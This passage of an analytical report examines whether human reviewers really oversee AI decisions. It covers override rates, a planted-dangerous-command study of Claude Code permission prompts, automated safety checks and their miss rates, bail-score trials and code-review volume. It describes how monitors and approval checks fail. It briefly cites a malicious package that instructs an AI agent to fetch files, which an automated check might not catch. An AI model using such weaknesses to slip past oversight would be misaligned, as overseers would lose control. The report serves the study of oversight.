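Polish job centres reported an even lower override rate. From 2014 until the government scrapped the system in 2019, software used a short questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. If the software was wrong in even 5% of cases, the clerks corrected at most about one error in nine. The 5% is an assumption, since nobody measured the true error rate, but few people would expect a short questionnaire to judge someone's job prospects correctly 95% of the time.

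The design of the screen can also make agreement easier. Britain's Home Office uses a tool that recommends immigration cases for officials to pursue. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International reportedly show that officials must give a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. It is reasonable to ask for reasons, since they help the department find faults in the tool and deter officials from acting on prejudice. But an official with a long queue can save several minutes by agreeing, which may be enough to decide a doubtful case.

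Requiring officials to give reasons for overrides but not for approvals lowers both $c$ and $f$. Officials will drop some foolish objections and some good ones, and the lower override rate won't show which. Requiring a reason for every approval would remove the imbalance, but officials would soon paste in a stock sentence. Asking for reasons on a random sample of approvals, chosen after the official has signed, seems more promising. It takes less time and gives officials a reason to think about every case.

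### Prompts and plans

The clearest evidence that approval rates depend on what people are asked to approve comes from software development. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code for a user. It originally asked permission before taking actions such as running a command. It can also write a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approved 97% of the permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans.

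Anthropic concludes that many users click through the prompts by reflex. The contrast between plans and permission prompts does at least show that users don't accept whatever the AI puts in front of them. A plan arrives at a natural pause, in ordinary language, and concerns what the user is trying to achieve. Permission prompts interrupt users dozens or hundreds of times a day, often with a technical command whose consequences they would have to work out. Users are unlikely to give each prompt the same attention as a plan.

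But the two rates measure different kinds of disagreement. A user may reject a sound plan because he wanted something else or has just thought of a better idea, and asking for another version takes little effort. Many rejected plans would therefore be neither caught errors nor mistaken overrides. Anthropic acknowledges that most commands are probably safe and routine. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a user who stopped exactly those would approve 99% of prompts. A 97% approval rate is therefore compatible with careful review, and users could reject 3% of commands and 39% of plans even if they read everything.

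Further evidence favours Anthropic's reading. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. It found that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was graded at least as harmful as damage to a live production system, compared with 2.4% of sessions in which an automated check reviewed the actions instead. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work, and the company was arguing for its automated check. It also ran a controlled study that tested attention much more directly, by planting dangerous commands among the prompts.

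The 97% figure also excludes actions that users had told the program to stop asking about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. An approval rate based only on the remaining prompts therefore understates how much people let through, as does a log that includes only the cases that reach an official.

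On 14 August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The check blocks actions that look risky, and the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users will see fewer prompts, and those they see should be harder cases. Approval rates from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable, because approving 97% of the remaining prompts would be a much worse sign than approving 97% of the original ones.

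### Checks from outside

An auditor cannot tell from the log alone whether the software is accurate or the reviewers are inattentive. For the offices in the table, she could have careful colleagues decide a random sample of the approved cases again, without seeing the AI's recommendation. She should expect to find about 21 errors per 100 approvals in Office B and fewer than one in Office A. Checking a sample of overrides the same way would show how many were mistakes. The two samples would give her estimates of $e$, $c$ and $f$, provided that the colleagues are more reliable than the original reviewers.

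Many organisations will instead point to appeals, which provide a second review without extra work for the reviewing team. If tribunals often reverse approved decisions, something is wrong. A low reversal rate is weaker evidence that decisions are sound, because it leaves out people who did not appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 40 people appeal and 20 of them win. The appeals don't show whether the other 960 refusals were right. Assuming the tribunal was right each time, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 20 to 980.

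The 50% may be too high as an estimate for everyone if people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It may be too low if the people the agency treated worst do not appeal because they are ill, cannot write a formal letter, or do not know that software was involved. Appeals against health insurers raise the same problem on a large scale. A tribunal may also reverse a decision because the claimant has produced a new document, so a reversal does not always mean that the original reviewer missed something.

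Appeals also catch errors in only one direction, because people don't complain about receiving money they were not owed. When a VioGén score is too low, even the person harmed may not know she has anything to challenge. Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation, a Spanish survivors' group, interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, and 35% said nobody had told them their risk level. The sample is small and came through the foundation's network, but women who never heard their score could hardly have appealed against it. Escarraman's family won its case against the state only in 2020, four years after her death.

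Time per case is more useful when an auditor looks at it alongside the override rate and the organisation assigns cases in random order, so that morning and afternoon cases are comparable. If review times and the override rate both fall steadily over the working day, the reviewers are probably getting tired, because the software's errors should be spread evenly across it.

Random assignment also makes differences between reviewers informative, because reviewers who receive similar files should face the same error rate $e$. Suppose three officials override 12%, 4% and 1% of recommendations, and all the overrides are justified. The software must then be wrong in at least 12% of cases, so the third official catches at most one error in twelve. This conclusion doesn't follow if most of the first official's overrides are mistakes, so an auditor would have to check a sample of them before accusing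 the third official of rubber-stamping. VioGén's average of 95% could hide a similar spread, and figures for individual police stations would be more informative than another national total.

### What a quota would do

A minimum override rate can force reviewers to overturn correct recommendations or let them leave most errors uncaught. A regulator or manager might require one because a very low override rate looks suspicious. Suppose an agency tells reviewers to override at least 5% of recommendations. If its software is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches all ten errors in a batch of 1,000 must also overturn 40 correct recommendations. If the software is wrong in 20% of cases, a reviewer can meet the quota by stopping a quarter of the errors, then approve the remaining recommendations unread.

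Reviewers would also choose the easiest overrides. An official might move a start date by a day or overturn a few borderline refusals at the end of the week, while leaving the difficult medical claims alone. Every office would soon report about 5%, and the rate would lose what little information it provides now. A ceiling on overrides would do similar damage, and managers can impose one informally by questioning reviewers whenever they disagree with the AI but never when they agree.

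Colorado's new rules create a milder version of this pressure. A recorded override helps an employer rebut the state's presumption, so a prudent employer has a reason to keep a few on file. Some of these overrides will be real, but to tell which, an inspector would need to ask what the reviewer noticed in each case and whether the override changed anything that mattered to the applicant.

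## How can one test whether reviewers would stop a wrong recommendation?

Override rates are hard to interpret because nobody knows which recommendations in the log were wrong. An organisation can instead experiment on its own review process. It can plant known errors and count how many the reviewers stop, hide the AI's recommendation in a random selection of cases and compare those decisions with the rest, or ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the AI's.

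### Three experiments

A benefits agency can plant errors by taking closed claims whose correct outcome it has established, attaching a wrong AI recommendation to each, and mixing them into the queue so that officials cannot tell them from live claims. The agency intercepts the decisions on these claims before any letter goes out and calculates the share of wrong recommendations that officials rejected. This is the catch rate, $c$, which cannot be calculated from an ordinary log. The agency should also insert some old claims with correct recommendations to measure mistaken overrides ($f$). The result holds only for errors like the planted ones. If the planted refusals contradict the first page of the medical report, but the real software goes wrong by misreading the last page, the test will overstate how many of the software's errors officials catch.

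An agency can hide the recommendation in some cases, which requires no false information. The software scores every case, but the official sees the score in only half of them, chosen at random. Officials will often agree with a score they never saw because they reached the same view. If they agree more often when they can see the score, the score caused the extra agreement. This tells the agency how many decisions the software changes, but not whether the changes are for better or worse.

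One test is to record the official's own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, and then record their final decision. If the official was right at first but switched to the AI's wrong answer, the review failed to stop the error. The drawback is that this step changes the review, because an official who must first commit to an answer has to examine a file they might otherwise have glanced at and signed.

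| Experiment | What it identifies | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Catch rate for the kinds of error planted, plus mistaken overrides if the test includes correct recommendations | Planted errors that are easier to spot, or more frequent, than real ones |
| Recommendation hidden at random | How many decisions the recommendation changes, and whether seeing it improves decisions overall | Reviewers who learn from the visible recommendations and apply the lesson to the other cases |
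| Own judgement first | The reviewer's unaided accuracy, and when the reviewer changes a right answer or a wrong one | A more careful review than the usual one |

### Good judgement and readiness to object

A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. Psychologists deal with this problem using signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes or no. Applied to review, it supposes that every recommendation arouses some suspicion. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever the suspicion passes a certain threshold. The ability to tell good recommendations from bad is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

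$$d' = z(c) - z(f)$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so $z(50\%)=0$, $z(84\%)\approx 1$ and $z(2.3\%)\approx -2$. Each hypothetical reviewer below sees 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong.

| | Catch rate $c$ | Mistaken overrides $f$ | $d'$ | Errors caught | Right recommendations overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 25 | 22 |
| Reviewer B | 84% | 16% | 2 | 42 | 152 |
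| Reviewer C | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25 | 475 |

A and B are equally good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but B objects more readily. C has the same catch rate as A but is only guessing. B is the better reviewer if a missed error loses a claimant a year's income and a mistaken override takes half an hour of a colleague's time. A is better if a mistaken override does much more harm than a missed error. A manager who tells staff to be more vigilant will probably move them from A towards B without improving their ability to tell right from wrong. Better documents or more time per case might improve that ability, which would raise $d'$.

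### Planting errors every day

Airports routinely use planted errors. While a security screener inspects X-ray images of baggage, a computer occasionally projects a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these projections, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

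The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners who did better on the projected items were more likely to catch the real ones. Few planted-error tests have had their results checked against a separate test like this.

Buser and colleagues also worked out how many planted items it takes to judge one person. A test's reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real ability and not luck. At about 100 items per screener it reached 0.7, provided that the items were hard enough for the average screener to miss more than one in ten. The usual advice is to demand at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. Making a test $k$ times longer changes its reliability from $r_1$ to

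$$r_2 = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

so going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many items, or about 390. Suppose the same figures held for benefits officials who each review 80 files a day, 2% of them planted. An official would meet 100 planted errors in about three months and 390 in about a year. The agency could estimate the catch rate for a whole office much sooner, because 400 planted errors spread over all its staff would put the figure within about five percentage points.

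Reviewers may also catch a planted error because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine images from a European airport. In about one image in six, the projected threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, and screeners found these threats more easily. The effect was small. By the study's estimate, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without the odd angles. The effect could easily be larger if an agency wrote its own wrong recommendations, since officials who know the software's usual phrasing may notice that something is off. Real errors from the agency's earlier audits would make better test material.

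People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Real bombs in baggage are extremely rare, and airports add images of fictional ones to scans partly to keep screeners alert, so the test improves the performance it measures. An office that plants errors in 3% of its cases cannot assume that reviewers would catch the same share of errors if it stopped. A one-off test in an office that normally plants nothing may also overstate reviewers' usual performance if they guess that they are being tested.

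How long reviewers have been working also matters, and officials who approve AI recommendations commonly do so all day. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, described a study in which busy screeners' hit rate began to drop after ten minutes and then fell faster. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how performance changes over longer periods.

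### One dangerous command

Anthropic applied the same method to Claude Code in a study it published in August 2026 alongside the 97% approval rate. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use the tool in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

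Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. If the full group was a fair sample of such testers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 11.6% to 15.8%, so sampling error is a minor concern. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result is a rate for the group and can't be used to tell careful testers from careless ones.

The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people get used to clicking "approve". However, Anthropic did not report how many testers were in each group or whether the timing of the command was randomized. Testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been the hastiest to begin with, in which case the drop overstates the effect of repetition.

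Anthropic then ran the same commands past its automated check. It blocked 937 of them (89%), and its rate stayed flat however long the session. The company also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Those figures are enough to fill in the rest:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
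| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers mostly did not catch what the software check missed. They refused 15% of the commands the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding a tester after the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that got past the software seem to have been hard for people to catch as well, so it would be a mistake to multiply the two miss rates as if the checks were independent.

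Anthropic gave no rate of mistaken refusals for either side, so nobody can calculate $d'$. A program that blocked 89% of all commands at random would have scored just as well. Assuming a rate for the testers gives a rough estimate of their $d'$. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, about the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, their $d'$ was about 0.8, and the check would have to block two-thirds of harmless commands to do as poorly. If they refused only one harmless command in a thousand, their $d'$ was about 2, and the check would match it by blocking about one harmless command in five. A tool that blocked that many would be nearly unusable, yet at Gusto, a payroll company that uses the check, only about 10% of sessions contained any block. So on these commands the check almost certainly distinguished harmful from harmless better than the testers did, and it also blocked more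 readily.

It is unclear how far the 13.6% applies outside the study. The testers had no code of their own to lose and were presumably keen to finish, which would make them less careful than a developer working on her company's database. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous, whereas real dangers may be harder to recognise. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody has measured either.

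Anthropic also had a strong interest in the result, because it sells the tool and was about to make the automated check the default, which allows longer sessions without interruption. It had the study designed, built the check itself, and did not list the commands in its announcement. If engineers had similar commands in mind when they developed the check, the 89% figure is too high. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provided a partial outside test using synthetic attacks, including some that Anthropic never saw. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog the next day that he accepted that people tire of confirming actions. However, he pointed out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation.

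### Does judging first help?

In a randomised experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that nine were right in the first ten cases, six in the second ten, five in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten cases they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

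Half the participants saw the recommendation before answering. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. Psychologists call the second arrangement *cognitive forcing* because it makes people think a case through before they can rely on the recommendation.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of cases to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the errors, when guessing would have caught half. Participants who judged first did no better, catching 52% compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

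The 13-point gap in the last block could be due to chance, since each group had 24 people and scores varied widely. The study gives good reason to doubt that judging first helped in this task, but much weaker reason to think it did harm.

Unaided accuracy in the judge-first group did not decline significantly over the four blocks, but participants' final answers were less accurate than their first ones because they often abandoned correct answers. Their confidence in their own first answers also fell faster than their trust in the system, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants came to doubt themselves before they doubted the system. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 volunteered that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said they had noticed when asked directly. Recording a first judgement therefore did not solve the problem, but it made it possible to measure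 how much the recommendations reduced accuracy.

Earlier evidence was more encouraging. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about research at Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. One possible explanation for the conflict is that a heart sound gives reviewers few reasons to compare with the AI's. A doctor who has written down three reasons for a diagnosis can check them against the AI's reasons, but someone who thinks she heard a murmur has only her own hearing to weigh against a system she believes is 96% accurate. Testing this guess would take an experiment with both kinds of task.

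The setting was also unusual. Participants had no patient and no other clinical information, and the system collapsed within 40 cases shown in a fixed order. Real faults may be slower or more subtle, and a busy ward would add fatigue and interruptions. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, a short essay on corporate oversight of AI, expects that a credit officer or claims assessor approving an agent's output fifty times a day would do no better than these doctors. He may well be right, but a test on heart sounds can't show how credit officers would perform. He advises executives to seed known errors into the work, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person.

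### Hiding the score from the judge

It would be indefensible to plant false information in some decisions, for example by giving a judge a fake risk score for a real prisoner. Researchers at Harvard and elsewhere instead randomised whether judges saw genuine scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula used in dozens of American jurisdictions. The PSA uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person or require cash bail.

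In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge the PSA only when the last digit was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported the first results, covering 1,891 cases. The judge released people without cash bail in 705 of the 943 cases without the PSA and in 705 of the 948 with it, so these totals show almost no effect from the recommendations.

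The PSA's recommendations had some influence on individual decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge could see it, with a standard error of 2.0. According to the counts in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, agreement rose from about 70% to about 75%. The recommendation therefore changed about 6 decisions in 100, or somewhat more if the judge sometimes reacted against it, although someone with only the log of visible cases could have concluded that the judge was following the software three times out of four. The totals stayed the same because the judge became stricter where the PSA recommended bail and more lenient where it recommended release.

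The experiment can also show whether the changes were improvements, which takes a little algebra. A judge can release somebody who then misses court, or demand bail from somebody who would have turned up anyway. The second error is invisible, because nobody learns what a person would have done if released. Let $W$ be the share of all cases in which the judge released a person who then misbehaved, $R$ the share in which the judge released a person who behaved, and $G$ the unknown share of people who would behave if released. Unnecessary bail is then $G - R$, and the total error rate is

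$$W + (G - R)$$

Chance divided the cases, so $G$ is the same on both sides and disappears when one subtracts the error rate without the PSA from the error rate with it:

$$(W_1 - W_0) - (R_1 - R_0)$$

All four quantities are observable. For missed court dates in the preliminary Dane County data, $W$ went from 23.1% to 23.3% and $R$ from 51.6% to 51.1%, so the judge's error rate was about 0.8 percentage points higher with the PSA, a difference well within what chance could produce. The calculation assumes that the arrested person does not know whether the judge saw the score, and that seeing the score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another.

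With a fuller analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement, and the judge did not reliably override the PSA in the right cases. But following the PSA alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by requiring bail from people who did not need it. So a reviewer can improve on a tool's decisions overall without being good at identifying which of its recommendations are wrong.

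A second trial, in four Utah counties, had a similar result even though the judges there were harsher than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases, which judges decided from written files without a hearing. Judges demanded cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they decided without it and in 46.1% when they had it. Overall agreement rose from roughly 42% to 48%, again by about 6 points.

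Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. These results are evidence against the idea that people always defer to AI. But judges have the training and authority to decide for themselves, and the PSA gives them only a few numbers on a printout, without any supporting argument. A language model that drafts a persuasive refusal for an overworked official may have far more influence, and the same experiment would show how much.

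### When software checks better than people

The Claude Code study suggests that asking a person to approve each action may be the wrong safeguard. If an automated check stops 89% of dangerous commands and a person stops 14%, insisting on human approval seems to put procedure ahead of safety. Some medical evidence points the same way. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants who had its advice were right only 81% of the time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* sets out the general objection that a human reviewer adds noise where AI consistently outperforms people.

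The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Price. Regulators would test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts would audit random samples once a product was in use. Price argues that dropping the requirement for constant supervision would make care available to people who have no specialist nearby.

An automated check hands the decision about whether an action is safe to a second AI. In this report's terms, every command that the check lets through is delegated, so the delegated share of Claude Code's actions rises towards 100% even as fewer dangerous commands take effect. The check reduces harm, but it also means that people stop practising how to overrule AI. Schlicker and colleagues note that handing tasks to AI may erode skills, and that requiring independent assessments may help preserve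 them even where it doesn't improve accuracy.

Still, the reply is weaker when the human approval it defends was mostly a formality. Testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands had already delegated the decision to the AI that proposed the commands. Replacing these testers with a better check removes very little real human control, though people do lose the opportunity to exercise it.

The two AI systems may also miss the same errors, particularly if one company made both. Willison gives the example of a malicious software package with instructions for the AI to fetch some files before running the tests. The command looks routine, and he doubts that any automated check could recognise it as malicious. A tired developer would probably miss it too. He prefers to run AI systems without access to data or tools that could do harm, which reduces the need for either kind of reviewer. Schlicker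 and colleagues also propose that hospitals and developers monitor results across many patients.

An automated check's catch rate is easier to measure than a human reviewer's, provided that somebody independent chooses the test errors. Engineers can plant ten thousand errors overnight and repeat the test after every update, whereas an agency needs months to assess one official. Automated checking also leaves people free to decide what the check should block and to review the few actions where a mistake would be worst. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. We don't yet know whether they would catch a dangerous one, because Anthropic's testers saw the planted command among dozens of routine prompts, and nobody has run the same test on people who approve three important actions a day.

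## How many AI actions does one person oversee?

Planting errors shows how well reviewers check the cases that reach them, but it takes months and a supply of realistic mistakes. A simpler check needs only a staff list and a case count, because reviewers cannot have reviewed a file they had no time to read. The *span of oversight* is the number of AI actions or agents for which one person is responsible in a given time. The official with eighty files to clear before lunch has a span of eighty cases a morning, and a developer who runs five coding agents at once has a span of five agents.

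### The ceiling on review

Suppose an agency has $R$ reviewers who each work $S$ seconds a day, a real review takes $t$ seconds, and $N$ cases arrive. The reviewers can finish at most $RS/t$ reviews, so the share of cases that get one is at most

$$\frac{R\,S}{t\,N}$$

In an invented example, an agency has 20,000 cases a day and 10 reviewers with six productive hours each. That gives it 216,000 seconds of reviewer time, or 10.8 seconds per case. If a meaningful review takes five minutes, the reviewers can finish 720 a day, or 3.6% of the cases. At least 96.4% of the decisions take effect without meaningful review, even if the log contains a signature for every case. Reviewing every case would take 278 people.

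Reviewers cannot inflate this ceiling by leaving files open, because it doesn't depend on what they click. The number open to dispute is $t$, the time a review takes. An agency may argue that a good AI summary cuts the review to one minute, which would raise the ceiling to 18%. It could test that claim by timing careful colleagues who work from the original documents, then checking whether faster reviewers catch as many planted errors.

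Cases also differ in how long they need. Suppose 12,000 of the 20,000 are unsigned forms that take ten seconds each. They use 120,000 seconds, leaving 96,000 seconds for 320 five-minute reviews. The overall ceiling is now 61.6%, but only 4% of the 8,000 difficult cases can get a real review. A manager should therefore calculate the ceiling separately for each type of case. Dividing reviewers' time by the number of cases also gives the seconds available per insurance claim or military target. The result overstates review capacity in every setting, because it assumes that nobody answers the phone, reopens a file or tires towards the end of a shift.

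Whether a low ceiling matters depends on how good the software is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, works out how much review a given standard requires. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, reviewers see a share $k$ and correct a share $c$ of the errors they see, then the share of final decisions that are right is $a + (1-a)\,c\,k$. To reach a target $p$, the reviewers must see at least

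$$k = \frac{p-a}{(1-a)\,c}$$

In Azevedo's example, the AI is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors they see. For 80% of decisions to be right, reviewers must see at least 85% of the cases. The agency whose reviewers can see at most 3.6% of cases needs software that is right 94.8% of the time to get 95% of its decisions right, even if its reviewers correct every error they see.

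Azevedo also describes a problem he calls masking. If the AI is right in 67% of cases and reviewers who see everything correct 70% of its errors, 90% of the final decisions are right. A manager who looks only at the 90% may decide that the software needs less supervision and move half the reviewers elsewhere, and accuracy will fall back towards 67%. Azevedo tested his wider theory mostly in simulations, but masking follows from simple arithmetic. Managers can avoid this mistake by logging each AI recommendation before anyone corrects it.

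### Sampling and exceptions

An organisation that cannot review everything has to choose which cases people see. Choosing at random lets it estimate the error rate, but directly corrects few of the errors. Suppose 5% of the agency's 20,000 recommendations are wrong, and its reviewers spend all their time on a random 720. After a single day, they would find about 36 errors, enough to estimate the software's error rate at between roughly 3.4% and 6.6%. About 964 wrong decisions would still stand.

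Sampling is more useful against faults that repeat. If an update makes the software mishandle one unusual type of claim, affecting 20 cases a day, the sample has about an even chance of including at least one of them on the first day and a 97% chance within five days. The agency can then fix the fault and reopen the other cases, if the reviewer recognised the error and the harm is reversible. It could not get back money it had already paid to a fraudster.

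*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes random audits to test whether staff at AI companies understand the research they direct AI systems to do. Auditors would pick a piece of work and question the responsible team about it, at short notice and without AI help. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, any release that depended on it would have to wait. If a fraction $f$ of projects would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is $1-(1-f)^n$. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of a company's projects would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. No company has tried the scheme, but it is attractive because a team that approved work it didn't understand would have difficulty hiding this during ninety minutes of questioning.

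The more common approach is to let software decide the ordinary cases and send the doubtful ones to people. With 1,000 errors a day and room for 720 reviews, even a perfect filter would leave 280 errors. If only half of the flagged cases are really wrong, people see 360 errors and miss 640. The software had the most confidence in the cases they miss, so reviewing the flagged cases more carefully won't catch those errors. The agency could set aside 100 of the 720 reviews for random cases that the software did not flag. That would give 500 in a working week, enough to show whether the error rate among unflagged cases is nearer 1% or 5%.

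Some programmers already work by exception review. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third, where people manage by exception. At the fourth stage, hundreds or thousands of agents run, most of them started by other agents.

### When the volume of code tripled

Software companies have the best records of what reviewers do as they get more work to review. A developer normally submits a bundle of changes, called a pull request, for a colleague to check before it is added to the shared code, and the system logs who looked and what they wrote. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies these logs at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests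 from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | baseline | 2.0 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

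The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The ceiling would produce this pattern if people had a fixed amount of attention and kept using it where they always had. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a proper review should have taken longer.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, since a sound change needs none. Pull requests with no human review are clearer evidence of missing oversight. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label and 32% had no human review. At least 22% were therefore AI-written and had no human review, even if every unlabelled pull request also went without one. Developers never merged some of these, so the share that reached the shared code may be a little lower. The company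 had also begun to let software approve some changes automatically.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of merged changes than before, and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the lost review may not have been stopping errors, or the errors may not have surfaced yet. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

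Bodkin and colleagues found the lowest review rates among the busiest accounts. They examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. Where they detected no AI use, a person other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests, much the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 points lower, but the gap vanished when they weighted contributors equally. They separately examined 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk, at least 300 in some quarter. People formally reviewed fewer than 30% of those.

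The bulk accounts did not necessarily use AI, because Bodkin and colleagues selected them by volume alone. In a fixed set of active projects, the rate was 40%, so part of the decline came from a changing mix of projects. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, they also found that AI-labelled changes were as likely as others to get a human review. In both studies, review seems to have thinned because there was more to review, and people seem to have treated AI-written code much like any other code. Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half across the open projects, including on code with no sign of AI.

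Using AI to review code as well as write it does not seem to have removed the pressure on reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) tested whether developers who used AI for review had less trouble with the volume of code, and found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the problem. However, overloaded teams may have been the first to adopt it. About 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review, which makes their reading less independent.

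The companies that build these systems face the same strain. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had become the bottleneck there. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

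### From approving to monitoring

An AI agent can turn one request into hundreds of actions, and people who use agents often stop approving each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked this among Claude Code users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the program run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the program in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

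Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A beginner who approves every command has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the program work and steps in when something goes wrong. The company concluded that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, and advised against rules that require people to approve every action. This is plausible, and the poor results of prompt-by-prompt approval support the advice.

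The interruption rate is weaker evidence that people are watching closely. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, so if experienced users' turns contain more than 1.8 times as many actions as beginners' turns, experienced users interrupt less often per action. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Interruptions in 9% of turns also don't show whether anyone was watching the other 91%.

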